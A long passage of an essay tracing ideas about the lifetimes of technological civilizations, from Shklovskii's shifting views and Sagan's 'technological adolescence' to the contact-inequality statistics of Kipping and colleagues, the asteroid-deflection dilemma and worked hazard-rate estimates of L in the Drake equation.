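Within a few years Shklovskii no longer believed in the crowded galaxy of the joint book. At a Soviet seminar on extraterrestrial communication in October 1975, he spoke about how rare suitable planets are. Later accounts often say that he came to think civilizations promptly destroy themselves, which is a poor summary of what he argued. Kukharenko's *Школа-семинар по проблеме CETI*, a participant's report, describes his view that possible neighbours recede rapidly as knowledge grows. One of his reasons was that astronomers had found many more double and multiple stars than they expected, which left fewer places for a civilization to live. For the same reason, Sagan said in his 1974 chapter that the fraction of stars with planets was more likely one half, but he used 1 to make up for a low figure elsewhere.

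Shklovskii published the full argument in 1976, in an article on the possible uniqueness of intelligent life in the universe. Nezavisimaya Gazeta's *«Отступничество» астрофизика Иосифа Шкловского* ("The 'Apostasy' of the Astrophysicist Iosif Shklovskii", 2021) quotes and summarizes his article. Shklovskii wrote that life has orders of magnitude fewer places to begin than astronomers had supposed, that nobody had seen any trace of cosmic engineering, and that existing radio telescopes could already pick up artificial signals from several hundred light years away. He concluded that we are alone, at least in our galaxy or the local group of galaxies, and that this view was now better supported than the traditional belief in many inhabited worlds.

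This pessimism about N does not depend on a short L. Self-destruction plays no part in the argument as Nezavisimaya Gazeta reports it, although Shklovskii had worried about nuclear war for more than a decade.

Shklovskii's case about planets has weakened since. Gertz cites an analysis of Kepler space telescope data that puts the number of Earth-like planets in the habitable zone, where water can stay liquid, at between 0.37 and 0.60 per star on conservative assumptions. The uncertainties are large, but that would mean roughly 300 million such planets in the galaxy. Shklovskii could still be right that life or intelligence rarely begins on them.

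The absence of astroengineering is a more interesting argument because it bears directly on Sagan's long-lived civilizations. A million growing societies, each hundreds of millions of years old, would be hard to miss. V. M. Lipunov, a Moscow astrophysicist impressed by Shklovskii's writing, tried to quantify the puzzle in an article in *SUPER RATIO*, on the website Русский переплет. He assumed that a civilization multiplies its activity by e, about 2.7, every hundred years, and calculated how much it would grow over the ten-billion-year age of the universe. The answer is a one followed by 43 million zeros. Lipunov concluded that the chance of seeing no "space miracles", Shklovskii's name for the visible works of supercivilizations, is effectively zero.

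But that number is better evidence that growth stops. No society can multiply its energy use by that factor, because the visible universe does not contain enough energy, and even a society spreading at the speed of light could not keep growing exponentially. Every civilization that lasts for geological ages must therefore stop growing. If most stop well short of Type II, a galaxy with many old civilizations could look empty. Lipunov mentions an "eastern variant", in which a society turns to contemplation. The astrophysicist Viktorii Shvartsman suggested in 1986 that we may be receiving messages without recognizing them, perhaps because they resemble works of art or games. The lack of visible engineering is much stronger evidence against long-lived civilizations that keep expanding than against long-lived civilizations in general.

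Many Soviet readers took the 1976 article badly. Critics accused Shklovskii of obscurantism, of losing faith in progress and of betraying the ideas for which they believed the philosopher Giordano Bruno had died in 1600. Shklovskii later called his earlier view "adolescent optimism". He meant that the hope of finding other civilizations was immature, whereas Sagan wrote about adolescence as a stage in the life of a civilization.

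### Intelligence as a dead end

Shklovskii changed his mind once more before he died in March 1985. His last article on the subject appeared that year in the magazine *Zemlya i Vselennaya* ("Earth and Universe"), and by Lipunov's account he gave up the idea that we are unique. He proposed instead that intelligence is a "dead-end branch" of evolution. In his view, civilizations arise elsewhere but pass quickly through a stage of exponential technological growth and perish before they can find one another. According to Lipunov, a novella by the science fiction writers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky inspired the idea. In the novella, a law of nature obstructs the growth of knowledge.

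Shklovskii, who in 1976 had explained the silence by a low rate of new civilizations (a small Γ), now explained it by their short lifetimes (a small L). Of his articles, this one comes closest to what the later accounts say of him. But Lipunov reports that even here Shklovskii did not say what kills civilizations. He compared intelligence to an overgrown organ, a trait that evolution has developed until it becomes fatal, like the bulk of the dinosaurs. Such a trait might do its damage through war, but the claim is broader than a prediction of nuclear war.

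Shklovskii supported this view by calling Earth a cemetery of species. About a billion species have evolved here, and only about two million are alive now. Those figures show that most species die out, but not that they die out quickly. N = Γ × L applies to species as well as to civilizations. If a billion species arose evenly over four billion years, one appeared every four years, and two million can be alive at once only if each lasts about eight million years on average. If nearly all of them arose in the past 600 million years, the average is about 1.2 million years. Civilizations that lasted as long as species do, and arose at Sagan's rate of one a decade, would number between about 120,000 and 800,000, which is within the range Sagan gave in the joint book. Shklovskii needed a reason why intelligent species should die out thousands of times faster than others, and the number of extinct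 species does not provide one.

Whatever the cause, it must also be extremely reliable. At Sagan's birth rate, a single long-lived civilization will usually be present somewhere in the galaxy if even one in 100 million survives for a billion years. Early death alone can keep the galaxy free of them only if it happens to nearly every civilization, whatever its biology or politics. Nuclear war is a poor candidate, because it depends on rivalries and decisions that could go differently on different planets. Lipunov likewise argued that the cause must be universal. He discusses a suggestion, published by V. Khlumov in 1987, that the universe is too simple, so an intelligent species learns all the laws of nature within about a thousand years and then perishes for lack of anything to discover. This resembles von Hoerner's loss of interest, but it is fatal and happens to every civilization. There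 is no evidence for it, and people seem able to live without discovering laws of nature.

Early death does not have to be so nearly universal if civilizations arise less often. If only one arose every 100 million years, and one in a hundred survived for a billion years, the galaxy would have no long-lived civilization about 90 percent of the time. Shklovskii's two explanations were therefore less opposed than they look, since rare origins and frequent early deaths could together explain why we see no other civilizations. Our future remains open if we are alone because life seldom begins, but if intelligence is a dead end, humanity will presumably die out early too.

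The 1985 article attracted little attention. Lipunov complained that scientists had met it with silence, and in the mid-1990s he believed it was still unknown in the West. Kardashev and a colleague, L. S. Marochnik, did not mention it in their preface to Shklovskii's memoir, written six years after his death. They praised him for having the courage to refute his own famous book, and recalled his 1976 conclusion that our civilization is most probably the only one.

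## Sagan's technological adolescence, from the 1970s to the film Contact

Sagan and Drake's 1975 *Scientific American* article, *The Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, which they planned in 1973, contains an early use of the phrase "technological adolescence". They wrote that intelligence and technology help a species survive, at least until technology also brings the threat of ecological catastrophe, exhausted resources and nuclear war. If even a small fraction of civilizations passed safely through "the early stages of technological adolescence", they argued, the galaxy might hold a very large number of them.

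### What Sagan meant by it

This may not be the first use of the phrase, and because both men signed the article, it doesn't show which of them thought of it. Sagan had expressed the same idea a little earlier in other words. In *The Cosmic Connection*, Sagan (1973) asked whether people could come to identify with humanity as a whole before they destroyed themselves, and considered what might follow "if we survive these perilous times". In his chapters on contact, he wrote that societies may commonly destroy themselves soon after they become technical, and he described us as a "backward, emerging, novice civilization".

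Sagan used the phrase more prominently in "The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence", an essay published in *Smithsonian* magazine in May 1978 and later reprinted in *Cosmic Search*. He wrote of "the period of technological adolescence we are now passing through". The troubles he listed included national antagonisms, nuclear arsenals, growing populations, the gap between rich and poor, shortages of food and resources, and unintended changes to the environment. Most of these could do great harm without ending a civilization, so the phrase covered more than the danger of nuclear war.

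Sagan applied the metaphor loosely. In the same essay he described optimists who believed humanity was "still in its childhood" and would soon grow up. He also used adolescence to mean restlessness, which need not be dangerous, when he suggested that perhaps only "adolescent civilizations" felt the urge to travel between the stars. That could explain why older ones had not come here.

Sagan used "maturity" to mean the wisdom to handle dangerous technology safely. *The Cosmic Connection* has his fullest account of what might have to change. He wrote that human instincts have hardly changed since people lived in bands of ten or twenty, while society has changed enormously. Loyalties have widened from the band to the nation, and he hoped they would widen to all of humanity and then to other living things. He thought the trend was real but "agonizingly slow". On this view, a civilization could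 make great technical progress without becoming any more mature.

Bernard Oliver, the engineer who directed a NASA-sponsored design study for a huge array of radio telescopes, used a similar metaphor. In *The Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, an article with the same title as Sagan and Drake's, he suggested that contacting other life might be humanity's "first step toward maturity". Sagan was more interested in what contact would reveal about civilizations that had already matured.

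### Why other civilizations should be older

Sagan argued in his chapter of Ponnamperuma and Cameron's 1974 collection that we are probably the youngest communicating civilization in the galaxy. By his estimates, one new civilization becomes able to communicate every decade, and humanity had reached that stage 10 to 20 years earlier.

He seems to have overstated this slightly, judging by his own figures. If a civilization arises every ten years on average, one or two should have arisen after ours by the time he wrote. Counting from Drake's first search in 1960, six or seven should have arisen by 2026. But in a galaxy of a million civilizations, nearly all the others would still be older than ours, most by many millions of years.

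Sagan also stressed, correctly, that the number of new civilizations each year does not depend on L, but the proportion of civilizations older than ours does. Suppose every civilization lasted exactly 100 years and one arose each decade. There would be about ten at any time, spread evenly in age, and one that had lasted 66 years would be older than six or seven of them. We are near the bottom of the age range only if many civilizations last far longer than we have so far. Long lifetimes are therefore a premise of the argument, and it cannot be evidence for them.

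*The Cosmic Connection* gives another reason to expect an advanced sender, one that does not depend on L. Sagan counted a society as advanced once it could communicate over long distances with large radio telescopes, which Earth had been able to do for only about ten years. A society ten years behind us could not talk to us, so this rules out senders less advanced than we are but allows a sender at our own level.

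Sagan expected our first messages to come from civilizations "only somewhat in our future", not from the oldest ones. He thought a civilization a million years ahead of us would probably use methods we could not detect and have more interesting societies to talk to. He compared us to people in an isolated New Guinea valley who communicate by runner and drum, unaware of the international radio traffic passing through them. He guessed that the society that first contacted us would have at least a hundred million times our power for signalling and about a hundred times our stored information. We would need about 1,100 years to reach that signalling power at the growth rate he used elsewhere to predict when humanity would command a star's entire output.

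### What one message would prove

In the 1978 essay, Sagan argued that a single message from space would show that it is possible to live through technological adolescence, because its sender would have done so. He was replying to people who concluded from the world's problems that our system was "destined soon to collapse". If they believed that every technical civilization must collapse, one long-lived civilization would prove them wrong. Such a civilization would also have refuted Shklovskii's later theory that intelligence is a dead end.

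A message alone doesn't show that its senders survived their technological adolescence, because a civilization can send one while still in that stage. Humanity did so in November 1974, when the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico sent a simple picture in radio pulses toward M13, a cluster of about a million stars 24,000 light years away. If astronomers there receive it and reason as Sagan did, they will wrongly conclude that we had already survived our adolescence when we sent it. Sagan's inference therefore also requires evidence that the sender is old, either from the message itself or from a calculation of which civilizations we are likely to hear from.

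A two-group estimate shows why an old sender is likely. Suppose a fraction f of civilizations last a billion years and the rest last 100 years. The long-lived share of those alive at any moment is then

f × 1,000,000,000 / [f × 1,000,000,000 + (1 − f) × 100]

If f is one in a million, the first term is 1,000 and the second is almost exactly 100, so about 91 percent of the civilizations alive are long-lived. The table gives the result for other values of f, with N calculated from Sagan's rate of one new civilization per decade.

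| Fraction that last a billion years | Long-lived share of those alive | N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.999% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 91% | 110 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 50% | 20 |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 9% | 11 |

If we are equally likely to hear from any civilization alive, the sender would probably be a survivor even if very few civilizations survive. The probability would be 91 percent if 999,999 civilizations in every million destroyed themselves within a century, and almost 100 percent if 99 in every 100 did. Learning that the sender is old would therefore show that survival is possible, but would be weak evidence of how likely it is.

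We could learn more from how easily we found the message. N is about 9,000 times as large when f is one in 100 as when it is one in a million, so a search of randomly chosen stars is far more likely to succeed early in the first case. A discovery among the first thousand stars would be good evidence that communicating civilizations are common. But they might be common because many arise, even if few survive, so we could not infer our own chances of survival from an early discovery.

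### The statistics of an older sender

Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020), in *Contact Inequality*, treated the age of a detected civilization as a formal statistical problem. They wrote of "intelligences" rather than civilizations, to allow for artificial ones, and defined L as the period during which signs of an intelligence's technology can be detected. They assumed that lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, in which short lives are common and long ones increasingly rare. If the mean lifetime is τ (tau), the probability density for a lifetime L is

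(1/τ) × e^(−L/τ)

They then assumed that the chance of detecting an intelligence is proportional to how long it lasts. The density for detected intelligences is then

(L/τ²) × e^(−L/τ)

and its mean is 2τ, twice the original. On average, we would detect an intelligence halfway through its life, at an age of τ. The mean age would be only half of τ if every intelligence that ever arises had an equal chance of being the one detected. This is the effect that von Hoerner had found in 1961, and Kipping and colleagues compared it to the prominence of ancient trees in an old forest, where few trees ever reach such an age.

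If we knew the mean lifetime τ, the chance that a detected intelligence was older than us would be e^(−A/τ), where A is our own age as a detectable civilization. The chance is 37 percent if τ equals our present age and 90 percent if τ is ten times as long. Since nobody knows τ, Kipping and colleagues gave every possible value up to some maximum a starting weight, then adjusted the weights to account for how long humanity has lasted. They found that a detected intelligence is more likely to be older than us than younger if that maximum is at least about 2.7 times our present age. That is only about 270 years if we count our age from the start of radio, roughly a century ago.

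This threshold does not depend much on the starting weights, which were proportional to 1/√τ. With weights of 1/τ, a common choice for an unknown length of time, it rises to about 3.3 times our age. The result does depend on allowing for mean lifetimes longer than that, and we can't conclude that such lifetimes occur from having survived for a century.

The "contact inequality" of the title is the disproportionate share of first contacts made by long-lived intelligences. Kipping and colleagues measured it with the Gini coefficient, a common measure of wealth inequality that runs from 0 (complete equality) to 1 (maximum inequality). When they set the maximum so that humanity is of median age, the coefficient was 0.57, and the oldest 1 percent of intelligences appeared in first contacts about four times as often as expected from their numbers. This inequality is mild compared with the two-group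 estimate, in which the longest-lived millionth of civilizations can account for 91 percent of those alive.

The difference comes from the assumption about risk. In an exponential distribution the hazard rate is constant, so a civilization a million years old is as likely to end next year as one that has just built its first radio telescope. The model therefore has no technological adolescence, yet it still predicts that we will probably hear from someone older. If we did hear from an old civilization, we could not infer that it had passed through a dangerous period into a safer one, because it might just have been lucky.

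Kipping and colleagues acknowledged that a constant hazard is a simplification. They chose it partly because it fits the lifetimes of biological families in the fossil record fairly well. It also fits the lifetimes of past human civilizations, which have a mean of 336 years. Neither is much evidence about societies with radio telescopes, as they partly conceded. They also considered whether civilizations become harder to detect as they age, as Sagan's comparison with New Guinea implies. Their conclusion would reverse if long-lived civilizations became so hard to detect that they were less likely to be discovered over their whole lives than short-lived ones. They thought this unlikely, because growing energy use and industry in space would tend to make a civilization more visible.

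The expected age of a sender affects what searches should look for. Kipping and colleagues argued that pollution and rapid climate change are poor signs because no civilization could sustain them for long. They preferred to look for technology away from the home planet.

### If nobody answers

Sagan wrote in 1978 that if a thorough search found nothing, the most likely explanation would be that societies destroy themselves before they can set up a powerful radio transmitting service. He hoped this conclusion would strengthen people's sense of responsibility to future generations. He therefore thought the search was worthwhile whether it encouraged humanity by succeeding or warned it by failing.

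Sagan estimated that astronomers had examined fewer than 1,000 stars, about a thousandth of the number needed. If there were a million civilizations among 250 billion stars, a search of 250,000 stars chosen at random would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one, and a search of about 750,000 would have a 95 percent chance. Finding nothing even then would be evidence against a million detectable civilizations, but it wouldn't explain why there were fewer.

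In the same essay, Sagan considered several other explanations, including that intelligent life might be rare. Some scientists had despaired, inferring that civilizations are few because we see no sign of their engineering. Sagan called this despair "quite premature" because such arguments depend on guessing the intentions of beings far more advanced than us. But his own argument from radio silence also depends on such a guess, because it assumes that civilizations that survive will transmit.

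Humanity is a counterexample to that assumption. By 1974 the Arecibo telescope could have communicated with a copy of itself anywhere in the galaxy, but the message it sent that year was little more than a demonstration. Sagan had pointed out in *The Cosmic Connection* that if every civilization listened and none transmitted, each would wrongly conclude it was alone. He favoured self-destruction as the explanation for a failed search mainly because he thought life and intelligence arise easily, but a failed search would also be a reason to doubt that they do.

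### Advice from the survivors

Sagan hoped a message might do more than prove survival possible. In the 1978 essay he imagined that an early one might explain in detail how to avoid technological disaster and make the "passage through adolescence to maturity". It might describe which kinds of cultural change lead to stability and which lead to stagnation or ruin, and offer solutions to problems of food, population, energy, pollution and war. He thought it possible, though perhaps not likely, that the future of human civilization depended on receiving and decoding such messages.

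Five years earlier, in 1973, he had been more cautious. He wrote that he did not know whether such advice was possible, since societies on different planets would have had billions of years of separate history. A rule that kept a society of long-lived, solitary creatures at peace might be useless to us. The advisers might also be wrong about why they had survived. Unless a civilization had learned about many others, it would have only its own case to judge from, and if it had survived by luck, it might credit its laws or its religion.

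Distance would also delay any advice. If the nearest civilization is 300 light years away, as Sagan estimated, it could not learn that we had radio until 300 years after we did, and its reply would take another 300. If most civilizations destroy themselves within a century, advice sent in response to their first signals would reach them too late. To help in time, an older civilization would have to broadcast continually to listeners it did not know existed. Sagan thought some might do so out of gratitude, having received similar help when they were young. The listeners would still need years or decades to decode the message, and he expected that applying it cautiously might take centuries.

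Sagan saw a more modest benefit in waiting. He observed that governments rarely planned more than five years ahead, while a society that sent a reply and waited 600 years for the answer would need unusual continuity of purpose. He thought even an unsuccessful search lasting decades would be useful practice in long-range planning. This benefit at least does not depend on what another civilization does, although there are more direct ways to practise planning.

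### Cosmos and nuclear winter

Sagan reached a much larger audience in 1980 with the thirteen-part television series and book *Cosmos*. In the book he recalculated N with a modified Drake equation. He began with the 400 billion stars in the galaxy and estimated that a billion planets had at some time produced a technical civilization. He then multiplied by the fraction of a planet's lifetime during which such a civilization exists. The Earth had had radio astronomy for only a few decades out of several billion years. If our case were typical and we destroyed ourselves soon, the fraction would be about one in 100 million and N about ten. But if one civilization in a hundred survived technological adolescence, the fraction would be about one in 100 and N about 10 million.

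This is ten times his earlier estimate because Sagan now let survivors last for nearly the whole life of their planet, roughly ten billion years instead of one billion. The rate is still one civilization per decade, or a billion over the galaxy's ten-billion-year history, and the share that survive is still 1 percent. He had no more evidence for the longer lifetime than for the 1 percent. The Sun will also make the Earth uninhabitable well before ten billion years are up, so survivors might have to leave their planet.

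In 1983 Sagan and four colleagues published calculations suggesting that smoke from burning cities after a nuclear war would block sunlight and severely cool the Earth, an effect known as nuclear winter. If the calculations were right, a war could destroy countries that had no part in it. The early estimates of L had mostly assumed that war could end a whole technical civilization, and nuclear winter made it easier to see how a war between two powers might do so.

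Writing in *Foreign Affairs* that winter, Sagan argued that the loss from extinction should include all the people who would never be born. He assumed a steady population of about five billion, lives of 100 years, and a future of ten million years, which he took to be typical for a successful species. These assumptions give a total of 500 trillion future people. By this measure, extinction would be about a million times worse than a war that killed hundreds of millions. The argument depends on counting the absence of future people as a loss, which many philosophers dispute. The future he assumed here is also much shorter than the billions of years he gave to the survivors in *Cosmos*.

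In 1986 the climate researchers Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued, also in *Foreign Affairs*, that the cooling after a nuclear war would be milder than Sagan had predicted and that the most apocalyptic outcomes were extremely improbable. This weakens Sagan's argument but does not refute it, because by his figures even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction carries an expected loss of 500 million lives.

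Sagan returned to the subject in a commentary for the tenth-anniversary release of *Cosmos*. He welcomed the end of Cold War hostility but noted that some 50,000 nuclear weapons remained, a tiny fraction of which could cause a nuclear winter. He said that the rocket, nuclear and computer technology that had sent spacecraft past the farthest known planet could also destroy our civilization, and he asked whether people would learn to use it wisely in time. A blogger later posted a transcript under the title *Our Technological Adolescence*, although Sagan does not use the phrase in it.

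### Contact, the novel and the film

*Contact* began as an outline for a film, which Sagan and his wife, the writer Ann Druyan, completed in 1980. The film stalled, and Sagan turned the story into a novel, published in 1985. Its main character, the radio astronomer Ellie Arroway, detects a series of prime numbers coming from the direction of the star Vega. Sagan had recommended this kind of signal in his 1978 essay because no known natural process would produce it. The signal leads to a longer message with instructions for building a machine.

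Sagan estimated that neighbouring civilizations were about 300 light years apart, too far for Arroway to receive a reply in her lifetime. In *Contact* he therefore placed the transmitter at Vega, only about 26 light years away, and gave its builders shortcuts through space. In *The Cosmic Connection* he had dismissed stories in which humanity builds a machine from alien instructions, because he thought nobody would do so without first understanding the science behind it. The characters in *Contact* build such a machine without understanding how it works.

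The film appeared in 1997, a few months after Sagan's death. In one scene Arroway says that there are 400 billion stars in the galaxy, and that if one in a million had planets, one in a million of those had life, and one in a million of those had intelligent life, there would be millions of civilizations. But her figures give 0.0000004 of a civilization. She also leaves out L, the factor Sagan had given the most attention.

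In a later scene of *Contact*, an international panel choosing someone to meet the aliens who sent the message asks Arroway what single question she would put to them. She says she would ask how they survived their technological adolescence without destroying themselves. The line is often associated with Sagan, and the idea is certainly his, but James V. Hart and Michael Goldenberg wrote the screenplay and the wording may be theirs. In 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, opened his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* with this scene, which he attributed to "the movie version of Carl Sagan's book".

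In her question, Arroway assumes that the senders once faced the same danger as we do. In Sagan's optimistic case of 1974, they would not have faced it, because they would have settled their social and political problems before they became able to communicate. A message from such a civilization could prove that long survival is possible, but its senders might have no idea what we should do.

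## Pale Blue Dot, the time of perils, and the comparison with growing up

*Pale Blue Dot* (Sagan, 1994), published three years before the film of *Contact* came out, sketched how a civilization might survive its own technology. The title refers to a photograph of Earth that the Voyager 1 spacecraft took in 1990 from beyond the outermost planet, and much of the book is about the worlds that such spacecraft have explored. Near the end, Sagan turned to survival and argued that people should settle other worlds.

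### The passage

In a chapter titled "To the Sky!", Sagan imagined a history that might have happened on many planets. Life begins and slowly diversifies. Intelligent beings evolve, and their intelligence helps them survive, up to a point. Then they discover that nature follows laws, and that knowing these laws lets them save and take lives on a scale never possible before. Almost at once they build things that can alter their whole world. Some civilizations set limits on what they will do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others, "not so lucky or so prudent", perish.

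Sagan did not define "time of perils," but he wrote of civilizations passing through it, which implies that it ends. He was describing a limited period in which a civilization is at high risk of destroying itself, after which those that survive face much lower risk. He estimated that our own critical moment would last a few centuries.

In a footnote he returned to his older metaphor and asked whether a civilization that had "survived its adolescence" would want to encourage younger ones by broadcasting. In 1978 he had hoped so, but now he also saw reasons for silence. The survivors might fear attracting an aggressive rival. Or they might worry that younger civilizations would wait for rescue and take less care of their own future, in which case a message proving that survival is possible could reduce their chances of surviving.

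Sagan led up to the passage with a list of technologies and the dates when people recognised their dangers. Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1920s and 1930s as a safe replacement for poisonous refrigerants, and nobody discovered until 1974 that they attack the ozone layer. Nuclear weapons date from 1945, but by Sagan's account nobody understood the global consequences of nuclear war until 1983, when he and his colleagues published their work on nuclear winter. A civilization can't limit a danger it hasn't noticed, so it may depend on luck alone for decades. The CFC case also shows that limits can work. A worldwide ban on production was coming into effect about fifteen years after the discovery, although Sagan warned that we would not know for about a century whether we had avoided real harm.

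The list does less to show that the danger ends. Sagan thought new technologies would probably bring dangers nobody had yet discovered, some perhaps more serious. If new inventions keep appearing, dangerous periods may keep occurring, and a civilization that survived nuclear weapons and ozone depletion could still be destroyed by a later danger.

Sagan also knew of no other civilization that had survived its time of perils. In the preceding chapter he described a five-year radio search with the physicist Paul Horowitz, which scanned the accessible sky on 8.4 million narrow channels. The eleven strongest signals met every test for an alien origin except that none recurred. If all eleven were genuine, Sagan estimated, the galaxy would contain nearly a million transmitters, which happens to match the number of civilizations he had calculated in 1963. If none was genuine, few or no civilizations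 were broadcasting strongly enough to be detected at the frequencies he had searched.

### Restraint at home, settlement elsewhere

Sagan thought our time was special because a species had, for the first time, become able both to wipe itself out and to leave its planet. The same technology brought both abilities within a few centuries, in a planetary history of 4.5 billion years. He therefore relied on both restraint and the settlement of other worlds to keep a civilization alive, each serving a different purpose.

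Sagan thought people needed restraint to deal with the dangers they were already creating on Earth. He believed humanity had decades or even just years to make sure the planet stayed habitable, and that this would require changes in government, industry, ethics, economics and religion. He admitted that this might be too difficult, because dangerous technologies might already be too widespread and too many leaders might care only about the short term. But he also pointed to the many lasting social changes that nearly everyone had once thought impossible.

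Sagan saw settling other worlds as insurance against natural disasters and any man-made catastrophes that restraint failed to prevent. If self-sufficient communities lived on many worlds, a catastrophe on one would probably leave the others untouched. The communities would also develop different customs and technologies, so one might avoid a mistake that ruined another. Sagan argued that this insurance was cheap, since the spacefaring nations would not have to double their space budgets. His estimate seems to apply to early steps, such as landing on asteroids and building bases on Mars. A base that needs supplies from Earth would not survive long after Earth's destruction, and Sagan did not estimate the cost of a self-sufficient one.

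Restraint has to come before settlement, because settlements would take generations to become self-sufficient, and Sagan expected the spread through the outer solar system to take many generations more. A civilization that destroyed itself within a century of inventing radio would do so before its settlements could survive on their own. Sagan wrote that we would surely destroy ourselves if we kept gaining power without wisdom, and he thought the people who eventually reached the stars would have to be more prudent than we are. He had drawn the same contrast between technical progress and maturity in 1973.

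He also considered whether a civilization could escape the danger by giving up advanced technology. A farming society with strict controls on knowledge would need a powerful elite to enforce them, and he expected envy, competition and rebellion to break the controls down eventually. A return to hunting and gathering would support at most a few tens of millions of people, so billions would first have to die or go unborn. Both societies would also be helpless against an approaching asteroid.

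### Asteroids and the power to aim them

Sagan thought that even a civilization wise enough not to destroy itself could not safely stay on its home planet, because asteroids and comets would keep hitting it. By his figures, an object more than two kilometres across hits the Earth about every million years, and one like the ten-kilometre body associated with the extinction of the dinosaurs hits about every hundred million. He estimated that an impact large enough to threaten civilization occurs once every 200,000 years. At that rate, the chance of going a million years without one is under 1 percent.

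Other planetary systems should have leftover debris too. Sagan cited a calculation that comets might strike the Earth hundreds or thousands of times as often if Jupiter had never formed. He concluded that few civilizations can last long without technology. He saw the choice as "spaceflight or extinction", and argued that every society that lasts must unify its world politically, go into space and learn to move small bodies around.

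This adds a condition to his earlier estimates of L. The survivors in his 1974 estimate lasted a billion years. If they had stayed on their home planets, and impacts had ended them after 200,000 years on average, L would have been about 2,000 years instead of 10 million, and N about 200 instead of a million. These figures are probably too low, since a civilization might rebuild after many of the impacts that could wreck it. If only a ten-kilometre object is fatal, L is about a million years and N about 100,000.

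Sagan and Steven Ostro, a scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, pointed out in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994) that anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push a harmless one toward it. The most widely discussed method was to explode nuclear weapons near an asteroid and nudge it off course in small steps. Sagan and Ostro conceded that aiming an asteroid is harder than deflecting one, but not by orders of magnitude. They had already found a candidate, 1991 OA, which was about a kilometre across. In 2070, about 60 megatons of explosions from a small number of existing warheads could put it on a collision course. Once astronomers had catalogued nearly all of the 2,000 or so asteroids of that size near the Earth, an attacker might need only a few years to find a suitable one and send it here.

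Sagan and Ostro compared the danger of misusing asteroid deflection with the danger of an impact. They assumed that impacts cause a global catastrophe about once every 500,000 years, which puts the chance of such a catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 5,000. They thought the chance of misuse was unknown but probably much higher. Astronomers would probably find a threatening asteroid decades or centuries before it struck, so humanity would lose almost nothing by waiting until one was found to develop a defence. By this reasoning, developing it earlier makes sense only if misuse would cause a comparable catastrophe less than once every 500,000 years, and no government or treaty could guarantee that.

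Comets from far beyond the outermost planets are an exception, because we would have only a few months' warning. Sagan and Ostro thought we probably could not afford an adequate defence against them. Comets of all kinds may account for up to a quarter of the serious hazard, or about one chance in 20,000 per century.

The weak point in their case is the estimate of misuse, which they supported with examples rather than a calculation. In 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of what Germans would need to survive, so a ruler may well want to ruin everything. But redirecting an asteroid takes time, requires a series of nuclear explosions that other countries might detect, and needs the help of many experts, who would be killed too. In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan acknowledged that German troops had not carried out Hitler's order to burn Paris, but replied that a secretive dictatorship could tell its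 engineers they were saving the Earth. That is possible, but it does not show that the chance of misuse is greater than 1 in 5,000 per century. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* rejects the concern.

Sagan opposed any attempt to alter an asteroid's path until the potential for misuse was much lower, which he expected to require large political changes. In 2022, NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and changed its orbit around a larger asteroid. Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits* returned to Sagan's dilemma after that test and called his assessment "rather grim".

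Sagan's solution to the dilemma was to wait. People could misuse deflection technology within decades, whereas the next great impact is probably hundreds of thousands of years away. A civilization therefore has time to become trustworthy before it develops the technology, though without it an impact will eventually destroy them. *Cosmic Collisions and Galactic Civilizations* (Ostro and Sagan, 1998), published after Sagan's death, applied the dilemma to the Fermi paradox. Civilizations that never learn to deflect asteroids would die from natural impacts, and those that do learn would die from impacts they caused. Like Shklovskii's claim that intelligence is a dead end, this explains an empty galaxy only if hardly any civilization gets the timing right.

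### The time of perils as a falling risk

Sagan came closest to a claim about hazard rates when he discussed a statistical argument by J. Richard Gott III, a Princeton astrophysicist. Gott assumed that we do not live at a special time in the history of our species. We would then have only a 2.5 percent chance of living in the first fortieth of its existence, so its future is probably no more than 39 times as long as its past. For a species about 200,000 years old, that means up to about 8 million more years. Gott's lower limit, which accounts for population growth, was 12 years.

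Sagan objected that our time is special because we have just become able both to destroy ourselves and to leave Earth. He concluded that our short-term prospects are worse than Gott calculated, but that our long-term prospects are better if we survive the short term. In effect, he was saying the hazard rate is high now and will fall. But he attributed the better prospects to spaceflight, and said he did not know whether it would delay extinction more than the new weapons would hasten it.

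He gave no figures for the risk during the time of perils or after it. Suppose a civilization has a 20 percent chance of ending in each of its first three centuries with dangerous technology, and a 0.01 percent chance in each later century. The chance of surviving the dangerous period is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. When a hazard rate is constant, the average lifetime is one divided by that rate, so the survivors last another 10,000 centuries, or a million years, on average. Every civilization enters the first century, 80 percent enter the second and 64 percent enter the third, which adds about 244 years to the average. The mean lifetime is therefore

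244 + 0.512 × 1,000,000

or about 510,000 years. If the risk had stayed at 20 percent per century, the mean would have been 1/0.2 centuries, or 500 years.

If civilizations remain detectable for as long as they survive, these means are values of L, and Sagan's rate of one new civilization per decade gives an N of about 51,000 when the risk falls and 50 when it does not. Civilizations in the two galaxies face the same risks for the first three centuries, so we can't tell from our own record of about a century with radio which case we are in.

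The falling risk produces the two groups that Sagan had assumed in his earlier estimates. About 49 percent of civilizations end within 300 years, and they contribute only about 90 years to the mean lifetime. The rest last about a million years on average and contribute nearly all of it. An online encyclopedia entry, *hazards to extraterrestrial civilizations*, quotes Shklovskii and Sagan's version of that assumption and objects that we can't say whether civilizations usually destroy themselves early or last, since we cannot predict even our own near future. The hazard-rate version does not answer this objection, but it shows that we would need to know how long the dangerous period lasts and how far the risk drops.

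The mean lifetime responds differently to each of them. This table keeps the 20 percent risk during the dangerous period and changes the rest:

| Length of dangerous period | Risk per century afterwards | Share surviving the period | Mean lifetime (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 centuries | 0.01% | 51% | 512,000 |
| 3 centuries | 0.05% | 51% | 103,000 |
| 3 centuries | 1% | 51% | 5,400 |
| 10 centuries | 0.01% | 11% | 108,000 |
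| 30 centuries | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1,700 |
| never ends | – | none | 500 |

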